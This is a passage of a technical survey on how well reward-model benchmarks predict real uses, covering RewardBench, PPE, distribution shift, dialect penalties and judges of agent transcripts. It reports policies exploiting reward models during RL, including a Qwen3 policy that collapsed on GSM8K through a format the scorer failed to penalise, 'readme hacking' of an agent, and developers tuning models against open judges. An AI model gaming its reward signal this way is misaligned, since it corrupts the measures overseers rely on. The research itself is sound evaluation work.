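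Suppose a judge passes 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones, whichever model wrote them. A model with 50% good answers gets a pass rate of 60%, and a model with 60% good answers gets 66%, so the judge ranks them correctly. Now suppose a developer has tuned the first model on the judge's scores, and the judge passes 60% of that model's bad answers. The first model's pass rate rises to 75%, which puts it above the better model. The judge's weights have not changed, but its error rate now depends on which model wrote the answer. The proof also doesn't extend to three or more grades, and reward models give far more than three.

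Open weights also let outsiders look for errors. Taylor and colleagues could audit the LAION-Aesthetics predictor without asking permission. Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, used overoptimisation to find flaws in COMET. They used the metric to select from many candidate translations between English and German, then studied the selections. COMET was not sensitive enough to wrong numbers and names, and training it on extra artificial examples didn't fully fix this. Researchers can test a proprietary judge only through its answers, and their findings may stop applying after the next update.

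Most of these advantages come from open weights, which LLM judges can also have. All five judges in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* are open models, from Qwen3 8B to DeepSeek-V3. A researcher can keep the judge's version fixed and still change the grading criteria. The main advantages of a conventional reward model over these judges are that it costs less and its score doesn't depend on the wording of a grading prompt.

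Open weights also make a judge easy to train against. If a leaderboard names an open reward model as its judge, any developer can download the model and tune a chatbot on its scores before submitting an entry, even if the leaderboard keeps its prompts secret.

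## What a reward-model benchmark says about a new use

People choosing an open reward model as a filter, ranker or judge usually pick one near the top of a leaderboard. The leaderboard shows how often each model ranked the better answer first on a fixed set of prompts. Users have different prompts, answers from a different policy and often a different purpose, so a high rank helps only if it predicts results in their setting. Several teams have tested whether it does by using reward models in practice and comparing the results with the models' benchmark scores.

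### RewardBench

RewardBench, from 2024, has 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen answer and a rejected one. A reward model gets a pair right if it gives the chosen answer the higher score, so guessing would score about 50%. The overall score averages the results for ordinary chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. In some coding pairs, the rejected answer contains a bug. In the safety category, refusing is right for some prompts but not others.

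Both answers in a pair belong to the same prompt, so the prompt offset does not affect the result. A high score is therefore evidence about uses that compare answers to one prompt, such as best-of-n, but not evidence that a single threshold will work across prompts. The newer benchmarks described below have the same gap.

### RewardBench 2

By 2025 the leading models scored above 90% on RewardBench. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder test. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are previously unpublished questions that real users asked a chatbot. In five of the six domains, each prompt has one correct answer and three wrong ones, and the reward model must score the correct answer above all three, so random guessing would score 25%.

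| Domain | Prompts | What the correct answer does | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Avoids factual errors | 84.6 | 75.5 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | Obeys a constraint, such as avoiding the letter u | 66.3 | 61.9 |
| Maths | 183 | Reaches the right result | 77.6 | 89.8 |
| Safety | 450 | Declines an improper request | 96.7 | 88.1 |
| Focus | 495 | Addresses the question the user asked | 98.4 | 80.5 |
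| Ties | 102 | Is one of several correct answers | 81.2 | 81.1 |
| Average | | | 84.1 | 79.5 |

These scores come from a revision of the paper after July 2025, in which the Skywork model had the highest average. Two LLM judges, both called LMUnit, followed with 82.1 and 80.5, and PGRM, a Databricks model, scored 80.0. Gemini 2.5 Pro, also used as an LLM judge, came fifth but did far better than the Skywork model at maths. The table omits language models released since then.

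Leading models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the first RewardBench. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, for instance, fell from about 95 to 76.5. Much of the drop is probably due to the format, which requires a model to score a correct answer above three wrong ones instead of just one. A model that gets 90% of pairs right would do this only about 73% of the time if its errors were independent.

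In the safety domain, one answer that declines the request competes with three that comply, so a reward model that favoured every refusal would do well. The ties domain uses prompts such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well there if it scores every correct colour above every wrong answer and the gap between right and wrong is larger than the gaps among the correct colours. That makes it the most relevant domain for judges, which often have to compare equally good answers.

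A model's rank can depend on the benchmark. According to *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a reward model with 1.7 billion parameters beat one with 70 billion on every benchmark the team tried except RewardBench and RewardBench 2. Other benchmarks test other languages and reworded prompts. Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that a better rank does not guarantee less social bias.

### Benchmark prompts in the training data

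A benchmark score is hard to interpret if the reward model was trained on the benchmark's prompts. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) assembled about 82,000 preference pairs from public datasets and trained two reward models on them. In October 2024 these models ranked first and seventh on RewardBench. Some of the training prompts turned out to overlap with RewardBench's. The team removed the overlapping pairs, published the cleaned data as version 0.2 and retrained the models, whose RewardBench scores went up.

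The overlap therefore doesn't seem to have inflated the original scores. The 27-billion-parameter model's RewardBench 2 score also barely changed, from 75.8 before the cleaning to 75.3 after it. But other developers had also trained highly ranked models on the Skywork data, so one overlap could have affected many leaderboard entries. The overlap could have arisen without anyone copying the benchmark. Llama models wrote the prompts in Magpie, the source of nearly three-quarters of the pairs, and a language model can reproduce questions it saw in pretraining.

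Removing shared prompts doesn't stop developers from choosing the training settings that raise their benchmark score. Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models without tuning them to either version of RewardBench. Scores on the two versions agreed more closely for these models than for other developers' models, which suggests that some developers had fitted their models to the first version.

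### Predicting best-of-n results

The same team tested 113 reward models to find out whether RewardBench 2 predicts success in best-of-n. The policy was Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model trained by imitation but not yet on preferences. It wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven tests, covering maths, coding, factual knowledge and other skills, and each reward model picked one answer. The reward models' average results on these tests correlated with their RewardBench 2 scores at 0.87. Scores in the benchmark's maths domain predicted results in maths and coding especially well.

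The team measured this correlation with a fairly weak policy. They also tried stronger policies, but so many of their 16 answers were correct that the choice of reward model made little difference. A developer with a strong policy can expect less benefit from choosing a higher-ranked reward model.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion with *RMB*, a benchmark that covers 49 kinds of request, 37 for helpfulness and 12 for harmlessness. GPT-4 Turbo graded answers from 14 language models, and the team turned the grades into more than 18,000 pairs and a set of longer lists. For a list, the reward model must score the best answer above all the others. RMB's rankings of reward models correlated positively with the results of best-of-5 tests, while RewardBench predicted those results poorly. RMB's lists generally predicted them better than its pairs did.

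RMB also shows that a single average can hide differences in what models do well. Among its ten best models, the rankings for helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of −0.57. Eurus-RM-7B got 68% of the helpfulness lists and 54% of the harmlessness lists right, while Starling-RM-34B got 60% and 67%. Someone choosing answers to coding questions would therefore want a different model from someone screening a dataset for dangerous advice. The labels have limits too, because human annotators agreed with GPT-4 Turbo on only 75% of a sample of helpfulness pairs and 78% of harmlessness pairs.

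### Predicting reinforcement learning results

Benchmark scores were a much worse guide to reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used 17 of their reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Before training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests:

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 result | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
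| Built on Tulu, with Tulu preference data | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Built on Tulu, with deliberately flipped labels | 3 | 6.1 to 42.0 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, with Skywork data only | 2 | 65.6 to 66.7 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

The last two columns average different sets of tests, so they can't be compared with each other. The benchmark did identify the very bad reward models. Among the nine in the first row, however, a 19-point difference on RewardBench 2 hardly affected the trained policy. The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and the best results in best-of-16, but they barely improved the policy. The one that scored 72.9 on the benchmark raised the policy's average by 0.4 points.

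Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B both descend from the Llama 3.1 8B base model, so even a difference in later training seems to matter. But the evidence comes from only three reward models and one policy. The experiment also excluded reward models whose tokenizers differ from the policy's, such as those built on Qwen or Gemma, so it doesn't show how they would have done.

The team advises developers to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model and apply it to a model from their own policy's lineage. This advice makes sense for someone training a reward model, but it doesn't help someone who wants to reuse published weights.

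A reward model can be a worse judge when it shares a lineage with a model it is judging. In another experiment, reward models built on Tulu, Llama and Qwen ranked eight language models' answers to 977 prompts. Each group tended to rank answers from its own lineage higher than the other groups did. The effect was slight, but it could change the result of a close comparison, and a benchmark score does not show it.

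### Testing trained models on people

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared benchmark results with people's opinions of the trained policies. One part of its benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), contains 16,038 human votes between answers from 20 language models. The other contains 2,555 prompts, each with 32 answers that a program can mark as correct or incorrect.

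To see which measures mattered in practice, they used nine well-known reward models to label training data for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Llama generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. The answer each reward model scored highest became the chosen answer, and one at a random rank became the rejected answer. They then trained a separate policy on each set of labels with DPO and collected 12,190 votes on Chatbot Arena, where people compare anonymous chatbots.

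The policy trained on labels from Athene-RM-70B did best, with an Arena score of 1216, against 1178 for the original Llama model. That gap means people would prefer its answers to the original's about 55% of the time. The policy trained on ArmoRM's labels scored 1189. Four reward models, including Nemotron-4-340B-Reward and both Skywork models, produced policies that scored slightly below the original, though within the margin of error. One of the two Skywork models led RewardBench a month later.

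Accuracy on individual human votes predicted these results best, with a correlation of 0.77. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the same results. With only nine reward models, the 95% confidence interval around 0.77 runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.95. The true figure is probably lower than 0.77 because the team picked the best predictor from many candidates.

The negative correlation for RewardBench seems to conflict with the results from Malik and colleagues, who found a correlation of 0.97 between RewardBench and RewardBench 2 across 17 reward models. The results probably differ because those 17 models ranged from terrible to good, while Frick and colleagues chose mostly models that already did well on RewardBench. So a benchmark that separates bad reward models from decent ones can still be useless for choosing among the top ten.

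PPE also measures how well a reward model ranks language models. Athene-RM-70B agreed with only 67% of individual human votes, but its ranking of the 20 language models had a correlation of 0.93 with the human ranking, because many errors cancel over thousands of comparisons. Across the nine reward models, ranking ability had almost no correlation with how well they labelled training data, so a reward model that ranks language models well may still be a poor source of labels.

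### Why accuracy isn't enough for training

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical reason why accuracy can be a poor guide to how well a reward model works in reinforcement learning. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between them. The algorithm makes answers with above-average scores more likely and those with below-average scores less likely, and larger gaps cause larger changes. If all the answers the policy is likely to write have nearly the same score, training hardly changes the policy.

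They measure this spread with the reward variance, calculated over the policy's own answers to a prompt:

V = average of [r(x, y) − mean score for prompt x]².

They then prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least

constant × V^(−1/3),

where V is now the average over the training prompts. If V is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. The bound applies to the true reward as well as to the reward model's score. Scores of 0.501, 0.502 and 0.503 can rank three answers perfectly, but a policy will learn very slowly from them. For a simplified kind of policy, the paper also proves that a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than an almost completely inaccurate one. The inaccurate model only needs to give one good answer a much higher score than the rest.

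V depends on the policy as well as the reward model. A reward model might separate a weak policy's answers clearly but give a strong policy's answers almost identical scores, so no single ranking of reward models can be right for every policy.

The experiments treated ArmoRM's score as the true reward and trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model. One reward model kept ArmoRM's exact ranking but squeezed the scores together, and it improved the policy more slowly than reward models that ordered only 59% to 66% of the policy's answer pairs correctly. After one pass through the prompts, V correlated with the gain in true reward at 0.83, and V combined with accuracy correlated at 0.94. Accuracy still mattered in longer runs, where policies trained with less accurate reward models stopped improving sooner and could get worse.

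Multiplying every score by ten would increase V a hundredfold, but it would also amplify the noise from sampling a limited number of answers. In preliminary tests, rescaling didn't change the pattern.

### Filters and judges

The theorem is about reinforcement learning, and most other uses don't depend on the spread of the scores in the same way. Best-of-n, rejection sampling that keeps the top answer to each prompt, and labelling pairs for DPO all use only the order of the scores. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n, but leave rejection sampling and DPO for future work. It makes sense that accuracy was a successful predictor in the PPE experiment, because that experiment used DPO.

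If a reward model gives nearly the same score to all the answers to a prompt, what a threshold filter keeps depends largely on the prompt offsets, the differences in typical score between prompts. When the model is used as a judge, the spread of scores within each prompt affects the mean reward but not the win rate, so two equally accurate judges could rank the same chatbots differently by mean reward.

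In the same experiments, a reward model trained on other models' answers was 76% accurate on answers of that kind but only 59% accurate on the policy's own answers. Benchmarks mostly contain other models' answers, so whatever the use, they can make a reward model look much better than it will be on the user's own text.

### An agent that picks reward models

*RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses an AI agent to choose the reward model. For each training example, the agent decides whether any of the scoring tools it already has is suitable. If none is, it writes a program to check the answer or searches Hugging Face for a reward model.

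The agent first checks whether a search result looks like a reward model, using hints such as "Reward" or "RM" in the name, and discards base models, chat models and anything unclear. The result must also link to a Hugging Face model page, and the model must output a numerical score. The agent then ranks the remaining models by relevance, downloads one and writes the code to run it. Before adding the model to its tools, it checks that its description of the model matches the documentation. None of these checks measures how accurately the model scores answers.

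The agent found 21 candidates and got 10 of them running. It rejected six for having the wrong design, three for poor documentation and two for their size. During training, more than half of scoring calls went to Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which was also the default when the agent found nothing more suitable.

The Skywork model leads the RewardBench 2 table, but it did badly as the only source of rewards. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B on a mixture of maths, coding, translation and chat. When the Skywork model scored everything, Llama's average over all the tests fell from 37.8 to 23.5, and its GSM8K score from 60.5% to 11.3%. When the agent chose the tools, the average rose to 41.7. Maths and coding results dropped sharply without the programs the agent wrote, so some of the advantage comes from those programs.

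In the same experiment with Qwen3-8B, the policy trained with the Skywork reward model fell to zero on GSM8K because it learned to put its final answers in the format of a different maths test. The reward model evidently didn't penalise this. A benchmark that compares finished answers from other models is unlikely to reveal such a failure in advance.

Feng and colleagues also tested the agent's judgement on about 400 questions from RewardBench 2. For each question, the agent read the prompt, the answers and a description of each of the 50 highest-ranked conventional reward models, then chose one of the models. The chosen models passed 90.4% of the questions, compared with 87.2% for the best single model and 78.4% for a random choice. The lead over the best single model is about 13 questions.

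The team warns that the agent is vulnerable to "readme hacking" because it relies on developers' descriptions of their own models. A better safeguard would be a small accuracy test, in which a user could label 200 pairs of answers from their own policy and measure how often the reward model matches the labels. If it matched 70% of them, the margin of error would be about six points either way, which is small enough to identify a model that does little better than chance on that policy's answers.

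## Scoring text unlike the training data

People who reuse a reward model almost always give it text that differs from its training data. The prompts may cover other subjects or be in another language or dialect, or the answers may come from a newer policy. Razin and colleagues found that reward models can be much less accurate on such text than on text like their training data. Anyone who knows which kind of difference to expect can test for it before trusting the scores.

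### What distribution shift is

Let P(x) be how often each prompt x appears in the training data, and P(y|x) how often each answer y appears with that prompt. Let Q(x) and Q(y|x) be the same frequencies in the new use. Distribution shift means that

Q(x) Q(y|x) ≠ P(x) P(y|x)

for at least some prompts and answers. It does harm when text on which the reward model makes more errors becomes more common. Suppose a reward model orders 90% of short pairs correctly but only 60% of long ones. If 90% of the pairs are short, as in its training data, its overall accuracy is 87%. On a dataset where only 20% are short, its accuracy is 66%, although its weights haven't changed.

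The 13% of errors on familiar text are ordinary error from other causes, such as noisy labels or too few examples. More training data of the same kind would reduce some of it but might not help much with long answers. Training on the wrong objective is a separate problem. If annotators chose the friendlier answer and the user wants the more accurate one, the reward model can predict the annotators' choices perfectly on any text and still be wrong for the job.

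Overoptimisation comes from selecting strongly for a high score, and it can happen even when every candidate answer resembles the training data. But selection also makes the winning answers differ from typical candidates. In the earlier example of a rare flaw that scores well, few candidates had the flaw, but most of the winners did when n was large. Testing a reward model on typical candidates would therefore greatly overstate how well it scores the answers users receive.

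### Shifts in prompts and answers

*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) separates two cases. In prompt shift, the prompts change, for example from Reddit posts to news articles that need summarising. In answer shift, the prompts stay the same but a different model writes the answers.

Filtering is most exposed to prompt shift, because a filter has to score text in every subject and language the dataset contains. A filter with a single threshold also depends on the prompt offsets, which may be quite arbitrary for unfamiliar prompts. A reward-model judge is more exposed to answer shift, since people mostly want to evaluate models newer than the judge. Its comparison of two chatbots can be unfair if only one writes in a style the judge learned from. Best-of-n with a large n and RLHF are the most exposed to the shift that selection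 creates.

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, measured prompt shift and answer shift separately. They took a small OpenAssistant reward model and English summaries with human preference labels, then translated the prompts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German. The last column shows calibration error, the average gap between the reward model's confidence in its choices and its actual accuracy:

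| Prompts | Summaries | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the summaries lowered accuracy about three times as much as translating the prompts. In another test, the team inserted, deleted or replaced words at random, and even completely random prompts lowered accuracy less than they expected. This suggests that the reward model judged the summaries largely without regard to the prompts, which makes it robust to odd prompts but could also make it overlook what the user asked for. The evidence comes from one old model and one task, so the ratio may not hold elsewhere.

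### Rewording that keeps the meaning

A drop in accuracy on new prompts is difficult to interpret because the new prompts may be harder than the old ones. Many studies therefore alter existing benchmark pairs in ways that should not change which answer is better. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) alters RewardBench in 28 ways, including paraphrasing text, adding typing errors, putting spaces around punctuation, wrapping text in rows of quotation marks and renaming variables in code.

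The test covered seven conventional reward models and three generative ones, all with high scores on RewardBench. Models of both types and all sizes lost accuracy, and some alterations pushed their accuracy below the 50% expected from guessing. The conventional model with the highest original accuracy lost its lead under 18 of the 28 alterations.

RewardBench's maths scores partly measure a preference for answers in LaTeX boxes. In its maths pairs, the correct solution always puts the final answer in a box, and the incorrect one always puts it under a heading. Swapping the two formats reduced accuracy from above 95% to as low as 73%.

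Some of the alterations are unlikely in practice, such as adding the comment "bad" after every line of a correct program. Plain paraphrasing usually did less harm. For a reward model that the team trained itself, paraphrasing caused a drop of 5 points in ordinary chat, compared with 15 for all the alterations together, but a drop of 12 points in safety. Some alterations also changed the scores drastically without changing the order of the answers. That wouldn't affect best-of-n, but it could move an answer across a filter's threshold.

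### Requests for different kinds of answer

A change in the prompt should sometimes change which answer a reward model scores highest. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) contains 1,097 test items, each with four answers to one question in different styles. Language models wrote a tailored prompt for each answer. For a question about armed robbery, one prompt requested a precise legal definition, and another requested an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop. The reward model had to pick the answer that suited each prompt.

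The best of 24 models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, ordered 70% of pairs correctly. It picked the right answer out of four only 49% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Zhou and Li also wrote two paraphrases of each prompt and checked whether each model ranked the four answers the same way for all three versions. Conventional reward models tended to combine accuracy with consistency better than generative ones.

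Distribution shift is probably only part of the explanation. A reward model trained on many people's choices learns something like their average taste, and an unusual request may call for an answer that most of them would have rejected. This would be a problem with the training objective, so more varied prompts would fix it only if the labels reflected what each prompt requested. *RMGAP* also uses language models to write the answers and the prompts, although people checked a random 20% of the items.

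*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests reward models on individual users' preferences. Skywork-Reward-V2 and InternLM2 reward models scored between 49% and 75%, depending on the model and subject. The paper attributes the above-chance results to overlap between personal and general preferences. A reward model can't be expected to account for one user's dislike of bullet points unless the prompt mentions it.

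### Other languages

In *M-RewardBench*, Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) translated RewardBench into 23 languages with Google Translate and removed examples with serious errors or concepts that don't translate well. They tested about two dozen models. On average, conventional reward models and DPO models each scored more than 8 points lower than in English, and LLM judges scored 3 points lower.

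The loss also varied more between languages for conventional models. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy stayed between 82% and 85%, while BTRM, a reward model built on Qwen 2 7B, ranged from 60.5% in Greek to 75.5% in Portuguese. A developer filtering a multilingual dataset with BTRM would get much noisier selections in some languages than in others. In general, models did better in languages with more training data.

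Part of the drop comes from the translations. Accuracy was 1 to 3 points higher with Google Translate than with a weaker translation model. But the preference labels seem to have remained valid after translation. Once the team had refined the data, native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish agreed with 94% to 98% of the preferences in a sample.

### Lower accuracy and a consistent penalty

A reward model's accuracy on one kind of text isn't enough to establish whether it gives that text lower scores. Suppose a reward model takes 0.5 points off every answer in some dialect. The ranking of answers within that dialect stays the same, and so does the accuracy. But if scores in the standard variety are normally distributed with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, a threshold of 0 keeps 69% of the standard answers and only 50% of equally good answers in the dialect. Best-of-n would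 also favour the standard variety whenever the candidates included both.

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) measured both effects for African American Language (AAL), a variety of English spoken by many Black people in the United States and Canada. They compared it with White Mainstream English, their term for what is often called standard American English. They removed programming examples from RewardBench and translated the remaining 1,843 examples into AAL using rules that AAL speakers had helped to validate.

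All 17 reward models tested were less accurate on the African American Language (AAL) version, by 4 points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. In one example, a user requested help interpreting blood test results. InternLM2-20B-Reward preferred an answer that recommended seeing a health professional when the text was in mainstream English, but one that eagerly offered to review the results when it was in AAL.

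To measure the penalty, the team kept the AAL prompt fixed and compared the scores of the mainstream and AAL versions of the same answer. The prompt offset cancels in this comparison. All 17 models gave the mainstream version higher scores on average. The table gives the gap as an effect size, which puts models with different score scales on a common footing:

| Reward model | Change in accuracy on AAL | Score gap in favour of mainstream English |
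|---|---|---|
| BTRM | −7 points | 0.37 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | −4 points | 0.69 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | −4 points | 0.85 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 | −2 points, not significant | 0.60 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | −2 points, not significant | 0.75 |

BTRM had one of the largest drops in accuracy but one of the smallest score gaps. RM-Mistral-7B had one of the largest gaps but no significant drop in accuracy, so a developer who checked only its accuracy on AAL would miss the penalty. FsfairX, the model that scored the Magpie conversations, showed the same pattern.

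The evidence from text written by people is less clear. The team also scored 2,365 pairs of AAL texts and mainstream versions, mostly from social media. Six models scored the mainstream versions higher, nine scored the AAL texts higher, and two showed no significant difference. These texts had no prompts, so the team had to leave the prompt blank, which is also unfamiliar input. But the rule-based translations can sound unnatural too, which may explain some of the penalty.

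Favouring an answer in mainstream English is not always wrong. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language (AAL) rated a chatbot that used AAL as less desirable than one that used standard English. That could justify a preference about how a chatbot replies, but not filtering a dataset with the same scores, since a threshold could remove AAL speakers' own writing.

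### Long inputs and agent transcripts

Many early preference datasets contain short chats, but people now want to score answers about long documents, research reports and records of agents using software. *LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested four generative judges on choosing between two answers to a question about a text of up to 128,000 tokens. Most did well when the text had fewer than 1,000 tokens, but the accuracy of all four fell below 50% by about 4,000 tokens.

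In some of these failures, the judges didn't follow instructions. They often gave their verdict in the wrong format or wrote an explanation that contradicted it. This helps explain how Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct could score 0% on one task at 128,000 tokens, far worse than guessing. A conventional reward model can't fail in this way, so these figures don't show how well it would handle long documents.

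Two benchmarks from 2026 do include conventional reward models. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *DeepResearch RewardBench*, compared research reports of similar length, mostly between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, compared transcripts of agents that plan tasks, call software tools and recover from errors. The table gives results for three of the scorers that appear in both:

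| Scorer | Accuracy on report pairs | Average accuracy on agent transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 | 63.8% | 61.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 68.1% | 65.9% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct, as an LLM judge | 81.3% | 69.5% |

On reports, the large LLM judges were clearly better. ArmoRM got only 58.8% of the 160 pairs right, with a margin of error of nearly 8 points, so it may have been little better than guessing. But Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini graded the reports that became the preferred and rejected answers, so the labels may favor other language models that grade similarly. People with or working towards PhDs did remove labels they found clearly wrong. The LLM judges' lead also depended on the task. GPT-4.1 was right on 92% of pairs but picked the best of three reports only 60% of the time, less often than Skywork's model or ArmoRM.

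On agent transcripts, the best LLM judge averaged 70.0%, barely above the conventional model INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B at 69.2%. On transcripts where agents had to recover from failures such as tool errors, the best model of each type scored 75%. Conventional models were only 49% to 59% accurate at telling a good refusal from an unsafe or unnecessary one, while GPT-5 reached 85%. The refusal category has only 51 pairs, but the difference is too large to be chance.

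Wang and colleagues also found that scorers often preferred agents that made unnecessary tool calls over agents that answered directly. A developer who filtered training transcripts with such a scorer would teach the next agent to make unnecessary calls. Beyond 32,000 tokens, the accuracy of LLM judges fell most steeply, probably because they have to read both transcripts at once. The accuracy of conventional reward models, which score one transcript at a time, declined more gradually.

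Other tests suggest that general ability and training on the right kind of text both matter. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) found that most conventional models were only about 70% accurate on long mathematical reasoning, and that generative models did better. According to *ToolPRMBench* (2026), larger scorers are better at grading the individual steps of tool-using agents, but size isn't enough without specialised training. *OSReward* (2026) tested judges on records of agents operating computers. Claude Opus 4.8 was the most accurate, at 89.7%, and the larger open-weight judges came within 4 points of it. These judges are general models, so the result doesn't carry over to ArmoRM or Skywork-Reward.

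There seems to be no published test of the older open reward models on answers from the leading models of late 2026. The research reports came from commercial research agents and from models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The transcripts came from models such as Qwen-Plus and DeepSeek-R1. This gap matters because ArmoRM and the 2024 Skywork models are still among the most downloaded reward models.

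### A policy that changes during training

In reinforcement learning, the policy's answers keep changing while the reward model usually stays fixed. This doesn't always make the scores unreliable. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes a judge whose developers calibrated it on answers from four older models, including Llama-3-8B and Claude 3 Haiku, and then froze it. They used it to train Qwen3-1.7B and checked 25,600 of that model's answers per run against an answer key. The judge's calibration error was 0.074, about half that of a simpler reward built on the same model, and its average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy. The test covered only a small policy and questions with definite answers.

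In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on a fixed test, but judges that answered immediately produced better policies in seven of eight matched comparisons. One possible explanation is that the reasoning judges were less accurate on the policy's new answers. The paper doesn't establish this, because the two types of judge were also trained differently and the model that graded the policies could be unreliable on unusual text. In one run, 94% of a highly rated policy's answers started with the same line.

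### Why the failure is hard to see

A conventional reward model returns a score for any input, including a good answer, a page of Greek or random characters. The score does not indicate whether the input resembles the training data. It may be low because the answer is bad, because the model gives lower scores to all answers to that prompt, or because it penalises the style.

The gap between two scores, which indicates the reward model's confidence, isn't a reliable warning either. When LeVine and colleagues added a few random words to the summaries, accuracy fell faster than confidence. Confidence fell to match only when the summaries had become largely nonsense. The scores were therefore most misleading on slightly unfamiliar text, which a user is less likely to notice than nonsense. Testing the reward model on absurd inputs could make its confidence seem more reliable than it is.

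### What the remedies catch

LeVine and colleagues tried to detect unfamiliar inputs from the scores alone. Their measure for a pair of answers is

S = −log(e^r(x, y₁) + e^r(x, y₂)),

where a higher S means that the input looks less familiar. They then took one familiar and one unfamiliar example at random and calculated how often the unfamiliar one had the higher S. It did so 73% of the time for translated summaries, 63% for translated prompts and 77% when both were translated. Guessing would give 50%, so the measure detects something, but it would miss many unfamiliar examples or raise many false alarms.

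Another weakness of the formula is that it depends on the prompt offset. Adding 2 to both scores lowers S by 2, although the reward model's preference between the answers stays the same. A prompt with a high offset therefore looks familiar, and two bad answers to an ordinary question look unfamiliar. Methods that use the reward model's internal activations, such as the penalty for unfamiliar answers in best-of-n, don't rely on the absolute level of the scores.

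Some developers train a reward model to estimate its own uncertainty. URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, one such model, was among the best conventional models on *M-RewardBench*, but its accuracy on ordinary chat was 21 points lower in the other languages than in English. Gureja and colleagues used only its scores, so they didn't test whether its uncertainty was also higher in those languages. If it was, a user could send the uncertain cases to a person.

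Disagreement among an ensemble's members can reveal unfamiliar text, but not an error that they all share. All 17 reward models in the dialect study favoured the mainstream version of an answer, so the median score of several models would probably still penalise dialect, and the models would disagree little about the direction of the penalty. Gehrmann found a similar problem with LLM judges checking whether an article supported a summary. Two reasoning models gave the same verdict 89% of the time, though neither matched the human labels on more than about 74% of the summaries.

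A developer who trains a reward model can make it less sensitive to wording. Wu and colleagues did this by adding a penalty for scoring an answer y differently from its paraphrase ỹ:

loss = (r(x, y) − s)² + α(r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²,

where s is the human rating and α sets the strength of the penalty. The table compares accuracy before and after the *reWordBench* alterations:

| Category | Ordinary training | With the paraphrase penalty |
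|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% to 78.3% | 90.5% to 82.6% |
| Harder chat | 70.6% to 54.1% | 66.4% to 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% to 75.3% | 78.9% to 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% to 65.9% | 84.9% to 69.1% |

The penalty lowered accuracy on the original text in every category but raised it on the altered text in every category except safety. It helped with alterations very different from paraphrasing, such as typing errors. An LLM judge also preferred the results obtained with the more robust model, both in best-of-64 and in fine-tuning on the selected answers. The penalty is applied during training, so it can't help someone who wants to use published weights unchanged.

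Someone scoring text unlike the training data can at least avoid using a DPO-trained chat model as a reward model. Lin and colleagues trained a DPO model and a conventional reward model on the same preference data. The two were about equally accurate on familiar text, but on unfamiliar text the DPO model was 3% less accurate on average and 7% less in the worst case. In *RMGAP*, the Tulu 3 project's conventional reward model ordered 62.7% of pairs correctly, and its DPO model ordered 55.4% correctly.

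A small labelled sample from the new setting can reveal a large loss of accuracy. By a standard calculation, about 60 pairs per setting are usually enough to detect a drop from 90% to 70%. Detecting a drop from 80% to 76%, about the average loss in the dialect study, takes roughly 1,700 pairs per setting. A sample of 200 pairs would catch a reward model that fails badly in a new language but could easily miss a loss as small as the one for AAL.

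A consistent penalty is easier to find and doesn't require preference labels. The user can write the same answers in two dialects or formats, keep the prompts fixed and compare the scores. About 70 matched answers would usually be enough to detect a gap as large as the smallest one in the dialect study. Someone who speaks the dialect should write or check the dialect versions, because a clumsy translation could create a gap by itself.

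## The values built into the scores

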